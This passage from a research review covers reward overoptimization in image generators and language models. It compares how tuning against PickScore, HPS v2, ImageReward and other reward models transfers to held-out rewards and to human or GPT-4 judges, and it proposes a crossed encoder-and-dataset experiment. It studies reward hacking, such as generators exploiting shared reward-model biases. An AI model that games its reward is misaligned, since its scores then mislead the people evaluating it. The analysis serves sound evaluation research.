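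|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.425 | 12.717 | 22.133 | 27.509 | 5.749 | 79.4 |
| Random | −0.001 | −0.032 | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.2 |
| Aesthetic predictor | +0.052 | +0.277 | +0.088 | +0.085 | +0.173 | +2.2 |
| ImageReward | +0.037 | +0.174 | +0.020 | +0.163 | +0.164 | +1.0 |
| PickScore | +0.029 | +0.176 | +0.121 | −0.187 | +0.001 | +3.3 |
| HPS v2 | +0.051 | +0.173 | +0.004 | +0.309 | +0.230 | +0.5 |
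| HPSv3 | +0.039 | +0.205 | +0.043 | +0.249 | +0.265 | +1.2 |

Most of the changes are positive, and they are far larger than those in the random control. The one clear exception is the pair of models that started from the same encoder. Training on PickScore's labels lowered HPS v2 from 27.51 to 27.32, and training on HPS v2's labels left PickScore almost unchanged.

Training on PickScore's labels raised the generator's GPT-4 score from 79.4 to 82.7, the largest gain from any single reward, but a team that checked the result with HPS v2 would have concluded that the generator got worse. Training on HPS v2's labels raised all five rewards in the table, so a team that checked with HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor would have reported a broad improvement. But the GPT-4 score rose only to 79.9, a gain about as large as the variation in GPT-4's ratings.

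HPSv3 was trained partly on both models' preference data, but its results here are more like HPS v2's. Its score rises by 0.230 after training with HPS v2's labels and by only 0.001 after training with PickScore's.

On EditBench, a second benchmark, training on PickScore's labels again lowered the HPS v2 score, from 23.08 to 22.93, and again produced the highest GPT-4 score, 59.6 compared with 57.0 before training. But this time training on HPS v2's labels raised PickScore by 0.109, almost as much as the 0.116 from training on PickScore's own labels.

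The statistical model cannot explain why optimizing one reward lowered the other while optimizing the second raised the first, because the covariance of two rewards is the same in both directions. A likely reason is that DPO changes the generator's weights as well as selecting from a fixed pool of images. The resulting shift in style carries over to new images, on which the two rewards may be related differently.

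The random control also changed scores more on EditBench. Training on random labels raised the CLIP score from 27.34 to 27.63, and training on CLIP's own labels raised it to 27.71. Without the control, the full 0.37-point gain would have looked like an effect of CLIP's labels, even though random labels produced a gain of 0.29 points.

### FLUX.1 Fill: HPS v2 raises everything

The team ran the same experiment on FLUX.1 Fill, a newer and stronger generator based on a transformer. The results on BrushBench look quite different:

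| Source of labels | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.429 | 12.760 | 22.327 | 27.476 | 6.055 | 83.9 |
| Random | +0.002 | +0.012 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | +0.003 | +0.063 | +0.010 | +0.044 | +0.020 | 0.0 |
| ImageReward | +0.005 | +0.063 | +0.009 | +0.042 | +0.023 | +0.2 |
| PickScore | +0.007 | +0.119 | +0.014 | +0.054 | +0.050 | +0.3 |
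| HPS v2 | +0.012 | +0.144 | +0.029 | +0.129 | +0.126 | +0.8 |
| HPSv3 | +0.012 | +0.095 | +0.013 | +0.058 | +0.051 | +0.7 |

No reward fell after training on another reward's labels. Training on HPS v2's labels raised PickScore by 0.029, about twice as much as training on PickScore's own labels did. The aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and HPSv3 also each rose at least twice as much with HPS v2's labels as with their own. GPT-4 gave its highest score to the generator trained on HPS v2's labels too, although the gain of 0.8 is only about twice the standard deviation of GPT-4's ratings.

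One possible explanation is that HPS v2's labels were more consistent. DPO uses only the order of the two images in a pair. If the preferred image is nearly always the brighter and more detailed one, nearly every pair pushes the generator in the same direction, and it moves further in 2,000 steps. The rows of the table would then differ in strength of optimization as well as in reward.

The changes are also very small. A PickScore difference of 0.029 corresponds to a predicted preference of 50.7% to 49.3%. The FLUX.1 Fill results show that the rewards agree on the direction of a slight adjustment, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if the generator changed as much as BrushNet did.

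When Yuan and colleagues trained on a reward's own labels, that reward's score sometimes fell. VQAScore dropped from 9.060 to 9.038 on BrushNet and from 9.081 to 9.075 on FLUX.1 Fill. CLIP's score also fell on FLUX.1 Fill, and Perception Encoder's fell on EditBench. Yuan and colleagues therefore judged all three to be unreliable evaluators. If a held-out metric is insensitive, a flat score is weak evidence that nothing improved. This could apply to VQAScore's flat result in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, which optimized PickScore.

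### Brightness, composition and colour

Yuan and colleagues looked at the images to find out why PickScore and HPS v2 disagreed. Training on HPS v2's labels led to bright lighting, complex compositions and vivid colours, while training on PickScore's labels led to dimmer, simpler and more muted images. They had GPT-4 rate these qualities in the generated images and in 1,000 preference pairs each from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, the datasets used to train the two reward models.

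| Difference in GPT-4's ratings | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet: HPS v2 labels minus PickScore labels | +5.7 | +8.0 | +10.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill: HPS v2 labels minus PickScore labels | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| HPD v2: preferred minus rejected image | +1.4 | +3.6 | +4.1 |
| Pick-a-Pic: preferred minus rejected image | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Qwen3-VL rated the trained generators' images too. Its differences were smaller but had the same sign in every case.

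The preferred images in HPD v2 are clearly more vivid and complex than the rejected ones, while in Pick-a-Pic the two hardly differ. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the preference data explains the biases. This is plausible for HPS v2, because a model trained on pairs in which the more colourful image tends to be preferred will learn to reward colour.

The explanation fits PickScore less well. Training on pairs with no difference in colour should produce a model whose scores don't depend on colour, rather than one that rewards muted images. Perhaps PickScore was responding to something else that occurs with vividness in BrushNet's outputs, such as a filled region that clashes with the rest of the picture. The gap in HPD v2 could also have another cause. Its images come from generators of very different quality, so if the weaker generators tend to produce duller images, vividness would correlate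 with quality even if annotators did not care about colour.

The biases also help explain why the two generators gave different results. According to Yuan and colleagues, BrushNet's images are already vibrant, and training on HPS v2's labels makes them excessively bright and unnaturally colourful. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, and the same training improves them. If people like a moderate amount of colour best, rewarding more of it helps a generator whose images have too little and harms one whose images already have enough.

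### More training and more judges

The team also trained on more data, either by generating more candidates per prompt or by using more pairs. With HPS v2's labels, scores on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 all improved with more data, but GPT-4's score dropped markedly in the later stages. If GPT-4's score was accurate, three held-out rewards failed to detect a decline in quality, including two that do not share HPS v2's encoder. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reward models share biases.

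PickScore's labels did not cause a similar drop, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the team tuned the learning rate and β separately for each reward before these longer runs. On BrushNet, the learning rate was 100 times as high for HPS v2 as for PickScore. β was also twice as high for HPS v2, which would offset some of this. Some of the decline with HPS v2 could therefore come from stronger optimization rather than from a worse reward.

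The team's remedy was an ensemble that ranks the 16 candidates under each of the nine rewards, averages the ranks, and pairs the candidates with the best and worst averages. In the original comparison on BrushNet, the ensemble raised GPT-4's score to 82.2, close to the 82.7 from PickScore alone, without lowering the HPS v2 score. After tuning and longer training, GPT-4's score reached 83.1 on BrushNet and 87.6 on FLUX.1 Fill. About 88% of the gain on BrushNet and two-thirds of the gain on FLUX.1 Fill came from GPT-4's aesthetic ratings, so the change was mostly in appearance even by the outside judge's ratings. All nine rewards helped to choose the pairs, so none is held out for the ensemble.

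Averaging reduces errors that differ between reward models but leaves shared errors in place. The extended study found signs of this with a variant called CaEN, which keeps the ensemble's selection rule almost unchanged but uses a different loss. CaEN's loss targets a specific gap between the preferred and rejected images, based on how often each beats the other candidates, whereas DPO keeps pushing the two further apart. On FLUX.1 Fill, this change lowered the HPS v2 score from 28.74 to 28.64 and raised GPT-4's score from 87.6 to 88.5.

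CaPO, an earlier method that uses a smoother version of the same calculation, shows the conflict more clearly. On FLUX.1 Fill it scored lower than the original ensemble on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3, yet its GPT-4 score rose to 88.5. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the original ensemble still exploited the rewards. They also found that CaEN could amplify biases that the reward models share, so they gave more weight to CLIP and Perception Encoder. Both had been poor evaluators in the team's own test, but neither had been trained on preference labels.

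### Pushing the aesthetic score above 9.5

Heavier optimization produces much larger changes. The supplement to *PRDP* reports an experiment that trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the aesthetic predictor as the target reward. The prompts were 45 names of common animals, and training used 250 rounds of 512 images. Unlike DDPO, the reinforcement-learning method used for comparison, PRDP includes a KL penalty, with weight β.

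| Generator | Aesthetic score (target) | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |

Both held-out rewards rose slightly with the strong penalty but fell a lot with a weak penalty or none. If the constant in both models is close to 100, the drops for DDPO correspond to a predicted probability of 89% on HPS v2 and 84% on PickScore that an original image is preferred over a tuned one.

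In this case PickScore and HPS v2, the held-out rewards, detected a failure that was obvious from the images. The generators trained with DDPO and with PRDP at β = 0.1 did not follow the prompts and produced similar images for every animal. The aesthetic predictor could not detect this because it scores images without using the prompt.

The row for β = 1 is harder to interpret because PickScore was higher than for the original generator, while HPS v2 was lower by almost the same amount. A paper would have described this result as an improvement in both quality and the match to the prompt if it had reported only PickScore, and as overoptimization if it had reported only HPS v2.

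The table also shows why a remedy is hard to judge by its held-out score alone. The generator with β = 10 has the highest HPS v2 and PickScore values, but it has the lowest aesthetic score of the four tuned generators. Part of its advantage comes from optimizing less. A fair comparison would stop each method at the same target reward.

### PickScore and HPS v2 under gradient optimization

Clark and colleagues described the transfer from PickScore to HPS v2 as fairly good, and their results can be used to measure it. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV, a version of their gradient-based method that reduces gradient noise. The scores are averages over the HPS v2 benchmark.

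| Training | HPS v2 | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 | – |
| Optimizing HPS v2 on HPD v2 prompts | 0.3536 | 100% |
| Optimizing HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3349 | 78% |
| Optimizing PickScore | 0.2870 | 21% |

Most of the gain remained after changing the training prompts, but only about a fifth remained after changing the reward. A good result on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that a different reward would also rise, even if the two rewards share an encoder.

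A gain of 0.0175 is still substantial, because it lifted Stable Diffusion 1.4 above every untuned generator in the comparison, including the best, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which scored 0.2786. Optimizing HPS v2 directly raised the score to 0.3536. Much of that extra gain probably comes from features that only HPS v2 rewards. Clark and colleagues noticed that training on HPS v2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic, which matches the bias that Yuan and colleagues later measured.

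In another experiment, Clark and colleagues optimized HPS v2, used PickScore as a check, and compared three ways of reducing overoptimization. Their tuning method leaves the original weights in place and adds a small set of new ones, known as LoRA weights. The remedies were:

- **LoRA scaling:** multiplying the added weights by a constant below 1 after training, which gives a generator between the original and the tuned one.
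- **Early stopping:** using a checkpoint from earlier in the run.
- **KL regularization:** penalizing the difference between the noise predictions of the original and tuned generators at the last denoising step.

Scaling the LoRA weights worked best. It also lets a team try many values after a single training run, whereas each strength of the KL penalty requires a new run. But the test evaluated results only with PickScore, and repeating it with ImageReward would show whether the ranking depends on the shared encoder.

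Zhang and colleagues provide a partial answer for their own remedy, TDPO. They plotted three pairs of rewards during training:

| Target reward | Held-out reward | Same starting encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | ImageReward | No |
| HPS v2 | PickScore | Yes |
| PickScore | HPS v2 | Yes |

The plots have the target reward on the horizontal axis, so methods can be compared at the same level of optimization. TDPO did better than both DDPO and AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT, in all three plots. The first plot is the strongest evidence, since the second and third are nearly the same test with the two rewards swapped. Zhang and colleagues also used HPS v2 and PickScore to evaluate the generators trained on the aesthetic score, and tested those generators on eight animals that were not in the training prompts.

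When Zhang and colleagues raised DDPO's updates per round from 2 to 100, the target reward rose faster, but the held-out rewards were lower at the same target reward. Two generators with equal target rewards can therefore be overoptimized to different degrees.

The images support the scores. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's animals all had the same painted style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO's images were more varied.

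### Penalties and matched comparisons in newer work

More recent papers use the same basic test. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, so that the generator receives feedback at every step. It also penalizes differences between the outputs of the tuned and original generators. To check for overoptimization, it optimizes the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward in turn and tracks HPS v2 every 50 steps.

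Methods without a KL penalty often ended with much lower HPS v2 scores, and the drop was largest when the aesthetic predictor was the target. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the predictor ignoring the text and to the generator being trained on only the 45 animal names, which makes it easier for the generator to lose the ability to draw anything else. For PickScore and ImageReward, they used the much larger prompt collections on which those reward models had been trained. Because the prompts changed along with the target, the experiment cannot show that the aesthetic predictor alone caused the larger drop.

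VARD with its penalty had the highest HPS v2 scores for all three targets, at what Dai and colleagues call a modest level of the target reward. As with *PRDP*, some of this advantage may come from weaker optimization, but other evidence suggests that the penalty does more than weaken optimization. After 500 steps without the penalty, direct optimization produced noise-like patterns instead of the painting of a pig that the prompt requested. The team also used FID, a standard distance between sets of images, to measure how far each generator's images had moved from those of the original generator. VARD's images stayed closest to the original's as the reward increased.

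Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) address unequal optimization in *Explore or Converge?*. Their method, SGPO, divides denoising into three stages and optimizes the preference reward only in the middle one, when the image has a recognizable structure but its details can still change. To evaluate it, they compare generators at the same aesthetic score on 12 other metrics. These are PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, and nine measures of fidelity, diversity and richness.

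Comparing methods at the same target score removes the advantage a method would get from optimizing less. Diversity measures also help, because a generator that produces the same attractive image every time can score well on any reward computed on one image at a time. Yan and colleagues report that SGPO outperforms competing methods on fidelity, diversity and richness. However, the three preference metrics provide fewer than three independent checks, because PickScore and HPS have closely related encoders.

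### The same pair of rewards can move either way

HPS v2 is the most common held-out reward in these experiments, so it allows a rough comparison. The table shows how much the HPS v2 score changed, in hundredths of a point, when another reward was optimized. The prompts and baselines differ, so only the direction and approximate size of the changes are comparable.

| Target reward | Generator and method | Change in HPS v2 |
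|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Infinity, selection (HPS v2.1) | +0.70 |
| ImageReward | BrushNet, DPO | +0.16 |
| ImageReward | FLUX.1 Fill, DPO | +0.04 |
| Aesthetic v2.5 | Infinity, selection (HPS v2.1) | +0.14 |
| Aesthetic | BrushNet, DPO | +0.09 |
| Aesthetic | FLUX.1 Fill, DPO | +0.04 |
| Aesthetic | Stable Diffusion 1.4, PRDP, β = 10 | +0.05 |
| Aesthetic | Stable Diffusion 1.4, PRDP, β = 1 | −0.42 |
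| Aesthetic | Stable Diffusion 1.4, PRDP, β = 0.1 | −1.89 |
| Aesthetic | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO | −2.07 |
| PickScore | BrushNet, DPO | −0.19 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1 Fill, DPO | +0.05 |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DRaFT-LV | +1.75 |

When the aesthetic predictor is the reward, the change in HPS v2 depends mostly on the strength of optimization. HPS v2 rises slightly at first, then falls steeply once the images start to depart from the prompt.

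The strength of optimization does not explain how optimizing for PickScore affected HPS v2, and the generator seems to matter more. The heaviest optimization raised HPS v2 the most, while a short DPO run on BrushNet lowered it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was an early model with many flaws, and fixing them would raise both scores. BrushNet already made vivid images, and toning them down raised PickScore but lowered HPS v2. Sharing an encoder did not stop the two reward models from disagreeing about colour or guarantee that either was right.

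In these experiments, held-out rewards were wrong in both directions. HPS v2 fell on BrushNet even though, if GPT-4's ratings are correct, PickScore's labels had improved the images. In the longer runs with HPS v2's labels, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and PickScore all rose while the images got worse.

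## Separating the effect of the encoder from the effect of the data

When the scores from two image reward models rise together, the cause could be a shared encoder, similar training data or better images. Comparing the public models cannot separate these causes, because most differ in encoder, prompts, labels and training recipe at once. PickScore and HPS v2 come closest to a controlled comparison, since they share an encoder and have nearly the same recipe. Yuan and colleagues still found that the two have opposite biases in brightness and colour, which suggests that preference data matters a great deal.

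No two public image reward models use the same preference data with different encoders. If a generator tuned on PickScore gains less on ImageReward than on HPS v2, the cause could be ImageReward's encoder, labellers, prompts or smaller dataset. The most complete experiment that varies only the pretrained network is on language models.

### Five pretraining runs with the same labels

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a text model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and keeping news summaries consistent with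 their source.

The 25 models for each task were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. A team comparing test accuracy would have had no reason to choose one held-out reward over another.

The differences appeared under best-of-N selection. One reward model chose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers, and the others scored its choice. The table gives the average scores.

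| Task and model size | Unselected output | Selecting model's score | Judges from the same pretraining run | Judges from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million parameters | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.73 | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
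| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

In every row, judges from the selecting model's own pretraining run scored its choices higher than judges from other runs did. Larger models still showed the gap, although on Helpfulness it shrank from 0.23 to 0.13.

These scores give a rough breakdown of the target's gain by source. Under the statistical model above, the fraction of the gain that carries over to another reward equals the covariance of the two rewards divided by the target's variance. For the largest TL;DR models, 89% of the gain carried over to judges from the same pretraining run and 76% to judges from other runs. About 11% of the gain was therefore specific to one fine-tuning run and 13% to one pretraining run. The remaining 76% includes real improvement in quality and any error that all 25 models learned from their shared labels.

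Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs from the same run.

They suggest that an earlier experiment understated reward hacking because it lacked this diversity. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then optimized a language model against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Both reward models started from networks with the same pretraining data. PickScore and HPS v2 also share pretraining data, but their preference data differs more.

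### Errors that survived different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues also combined five reward models into an ensemble. On TL;DR, with reward models of the largest size, the selected output beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time using a single model, 87.3% using an average over five fine-tuning runs, and 90.0% using an average over five pretraining runs. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

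Under reinforcement learning, the T5 judge's scores sometimes fell as optimization continued, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of models from different pretraining runs. Scores from PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, showed more of these declines. The T5 judge's scores may have missed some of the overoptimization because of the shared labels. But PaLM 2 also differed in design and pretraining, so this comparison has the same confound as the one between image models.

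Some failures occurred with every ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In the training data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more, so the reward models had apparently learned a much stronger preference for length and copying than the labels showed.

The labels explain some shared failures less easily. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, but only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. All five pretrained models had the same architecture and drew on the same web corpus, so this error could have come from the architecture, the corpus, or the way such models extrapolate.

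### Later studies of language models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closer to a crossed design by training reward models from small Llama and Gemma language models on two separate preference datasets, with identical settings. They then used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and friendship higher.

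Changing the dataset made little difference to this gap, but adding data narrowed it. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. PickScore and HPS v2 each had over 500,000 pairs, but a threshold for one bias in small language models is weak evidence about images.

Other biases seem to come mainly from the preference data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how preferences shift when the opening phrase of a text changes. Each base model had its own pattern before preference training, but afterwards the patterns were similar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on the same dataset relied too heavily on features that were already unbalanced in it. Preference training may overwrite a bias when the labels are relevant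 to it and otherwise leave it unchanged, which would reconcile these results.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports both effects. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models did, even when the analysis separated the reward models by training data. Training data had a separate effect, since models trained on preferences from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's outputs more.

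Models with separate origins can also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models prompted to act as judges. Strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a strong model and a small open one was only 0.07. Some of the errors that strong models share could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because an accurate judge is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

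### What the image evidence can show

The T5 experiment shows that equally accurate reward models can share errors from pretraining, and that optimization can exploit those errors. The sizes of its effects do not carry over to images, because CLIP and BLIP differ in design, training task and much of their data, whereas the T5 runs differed only by a seed. CLIP and BLIP rewards probably share fewer pretraining errors than two T5 runs do, but nobody appears to have measured this.

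The closest controlled comparison is in the ImageReward paper. Xu and colleagues trained CLIP and BLIP on the same labels:

| Training prompts | CLIP accuracy | BLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | – | 63.18% |
| 4,000 | 61.87% | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 62.98% | 65.14% |

BLIP did as well with 1,000 prompts as CLIP did with 8,000. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also found BLIP more accurate when both encoders were trained on AI-generated labels. But accuracy is weak evidence of shared error. Given their accuracies, the CLIP and BLIP models in the last row could agree on anywhere from 28% to 98% of the pairs.

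Ma and colleagues trained three encoders on HPSv3's data under the same conditions. The last row is HPSv3 itself, and the columns give accuracy on the same four test sets as before.

| Encoder | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

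The smaller Qwen model beat CLIP only on HPDv3, so the gain from changing encoders depends heavily on size. The training data also matters. The CLIP model in the table reached 63.9% on Pick-a-Pic, while PickScore, which started from the same type of CLIP model and learned only from Pick-a-Pic, reached 70.5%. These results cover only some combinations of encoder and dataset, PickScore's training recipe differs from that of the models in the table, and nobody optimized a generator against each reward model.

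Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested reward models for specific errors by showing each model one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that the image's general appeal could not decide the answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | Attributes or objects swapped | Position wrong |
|---|---|---|
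| CLIP | 71.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageReward | 83.9% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no preference training | 95.7% | 97.0% |

ImageReward does better than the CLIP models when attributes are swapped, as it did on the colour prompts, but the CLIP and BLIP models all perform at chance on position. HPSv3 does much better on position, but worse than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL. Su and colleagues attribute this drop to preference training, but its exact size is uncertain because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting model, while Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL.

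In a second experiment, Su and colleagues kept the encoder fixed. Training a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's preference pairs damaged its visual reasoning. They then added about 37,000 pairs, each with one image and two captions. The model trained on both kinds of pairs kept much more of its visual reasoning and still reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageReward's test set.

Their explanation is that ordinary preference pairs allow a shortcut. When two images for a prompt differ in both attractiveness and correctness, a model can often predict the label from attractiveness alone. When a pair instead consists of one image with two captions, attractiveness cancels out of the loss. Ordinary preference data could therefore teach the same shortcut to reward models with very different encoders.

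In the most recent experiment that optimizes a generator on two well-separated rewards, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026) tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore and, separately, on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website. In both cases the target reward kept rising after quality levelled off and began to fall.

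The outside judges disagreed about which reward worked better. Gemini preferred the Arena-tuned generator to the original on 50.7% of prompts and the PickScore-tuned one on 46.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 41.7% and 51.7%. The two rewards differ in encoder, labels and amount of data, so these win rates could not separate the effects of these differences even if the judges had agreed.

Ban and colleagues varied the amount of data with the encoder fixed. They tuned a generator using checkpoints of the Arena model trained on 10,000 to 5.6 million votes, along with other rewards for following the prompt. The generator's win rate with Gemini rose from 53.7% to 64.2%. More votes helped, but the experiment used one random seed and did not test whether the extra data made the reward's errors less like those of other models.

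### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to cross image encoders with preference datasets and then optimize a generator on each resulting reward model. The smallest version would need four reward models, with CLIP and BLIP each fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic and on HPD v2. The datasets should supply equal numbers of pairs, and each encoder should have its own tuned learning rate. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would show how much two models with the same encoder and data differ.

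The team would optimize the same generator against each reward model and score every result with all four. For encoder e and dataset d, the earlier statistical model becomes

$$R_{ed} = Q + C + A_e + B_d + E_{ed}$$

Here Q is quality, C is an error common to all four models, A comes from the encoder, B comes from the dataset, and E is private to one model. Suppose these terms are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Best-of-16 selection would then produce these average gains:

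| Judge | Terms in common with the target | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Target reward | All | 3.06 |
| Same encoder, different data | Q, C, A | 2.04 |
| Different encoder, same data | Q, C, B | 1.78 |
| Different encoder and data | Q, C | 1.53 |
| People | Q | 1.02 |

Subtracting 1.53 from the two gains above it gives 0.51 for the encoder and 0.25 for the data. We cannot determine from the reward models' scores alone how much of the 1.53 comes from Q and how much from C. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this holds for any number of judges, because adding a function of the image to quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. They also show that noise in a single measure of quality looks like an error common to all the judges, so the experiment should use two independent panels of raters.

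The encoder term may reflect a real improvement in the images if, for example, BLIP detects swapped colours that CLIP misses. To find out, people would need to rate images from the generators tuned on all four rewards, including images for prompts about colour, counting and position.

"Data" includes prompts, images and labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the team could have contractors relabel some Pick-a-Pic images under HPD v2's instructions and train another pair of reward models on the result. The team should also include a control with random labels and test at least two generators, since BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill responded so differently to the same rewards.

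Human ratings would account for most of the cost, because models like PickScore are quick to train. Comparing four tuned generators with the original at three stages of training, on 500 prompts, requires 6,000 image pairs. If each member of two three-person panels rates every pair, that is 36,000 judgements, about 6% of the number of training pairs in Pick-a-Pic.

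## Checks against human judgement and visible defects

Nobody has run the full experiment described above, but in several smaller studies people have judged images from optimized generators. Other studies have checked for visible defects, such as duplicated limbs.

### Selecting the best of 64 images

An appendix to the ImageReward paper compares ImageReward, PickScore and the first version of HPS as target rewards. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. They also used ReFL to tune the generator on each reward. Annotators then ranked the images for each prompt, and ImageReward scored them.

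Some prompts came from real users and others from MT Bench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the result to an image from the original generator.

| Method and target reward | ImageReward, user prompts | Win rate, user prompts | ImageReward, MT Bench | Win rate, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.106 | – | 0.186 | – |
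| Best of 64, HPS | 0.627 | 67.2% | 0.679 | 69.2% |
| Best of 64, PickScore | 0.703 | 72.2% | 0.758 | 72.7% |
| Best of 64, ImageReward | 1.337 | 73.3% | 1.410 | 74.4% |
| ReFL, HPS | 0.475 | 52.9% | 0.465 | 52.9% |
| ReFL, PickScore | 0.462 | 56.9% | 0.491 | 55.1% |
| ReFL, ImageReward | 0.607 | 58.4% | 0.482 | 58.7% |

On user prompts, selecting images by PickScore raised the ImageReward score by 0.60, about half of the 1.23 gained by selecting on ImageReward itself. People preferred the selected images to the originals in 72% of comparisons for PickScore and 73% for ImageReward, so the held-out gain accompanied a real improvement. The extra 0.63 points from selecting on ImageReward added only about one percentage point to the win rate.

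These numbers also give an indirect estimate of how closely the rewards agree. In the statistical model, the correlation between PickScore and ImageReward equals the gain in ImageReward from selecting by PickScore, divided by the gain from selecting by ImageReward itself. For images of the same prompt, the estimated correlation is 0.49 between PickScore and ImageReward and 0.42 between HPS and ImageReward. The MT Bench results give similar values, 0.47 and 0.40.

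The share of the held-out gain that reflects better quality is then the product of the two rewards' correlations with quality, divided by their correlation with each other. Noise in human judgements pulls win rates toward 50%, and ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another on only 65% of pairs. If the raters in this comparison were equally noisy, each reward's correlation with quality was a little over 0.5, and about 60% of the held-out gain reflected better quality.

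That estimate is very uncertain. If annotators ranked all seven images for each prompt, the win counts imply about 200 rankings per prompt set, so each win rate has a margin of error of about seven points. With that error alone, the real share could be anywhere from a quarter of the gain to all of it. A study of this size can show that people prefer the selected images, but it is far too small to measure the shared error.

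The raters were not fully independent of ImageReward either. They appear to have followed the rules that Xu and colleagues wrote for ImageReward's training labels. Those rules usually put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of the match to the prompt. Raters given other instructions might have ranked PickScore equal to or above ImageReward.

### Small differences after fine-tuning

Optimization was much weaker in the ReFL runs, where the reward loss had a weight of 0.001 and half of each training batch consisted of ordinary image–text pairs. People preferred the tuned generators to the original in only 53% to 59% of comparisons.

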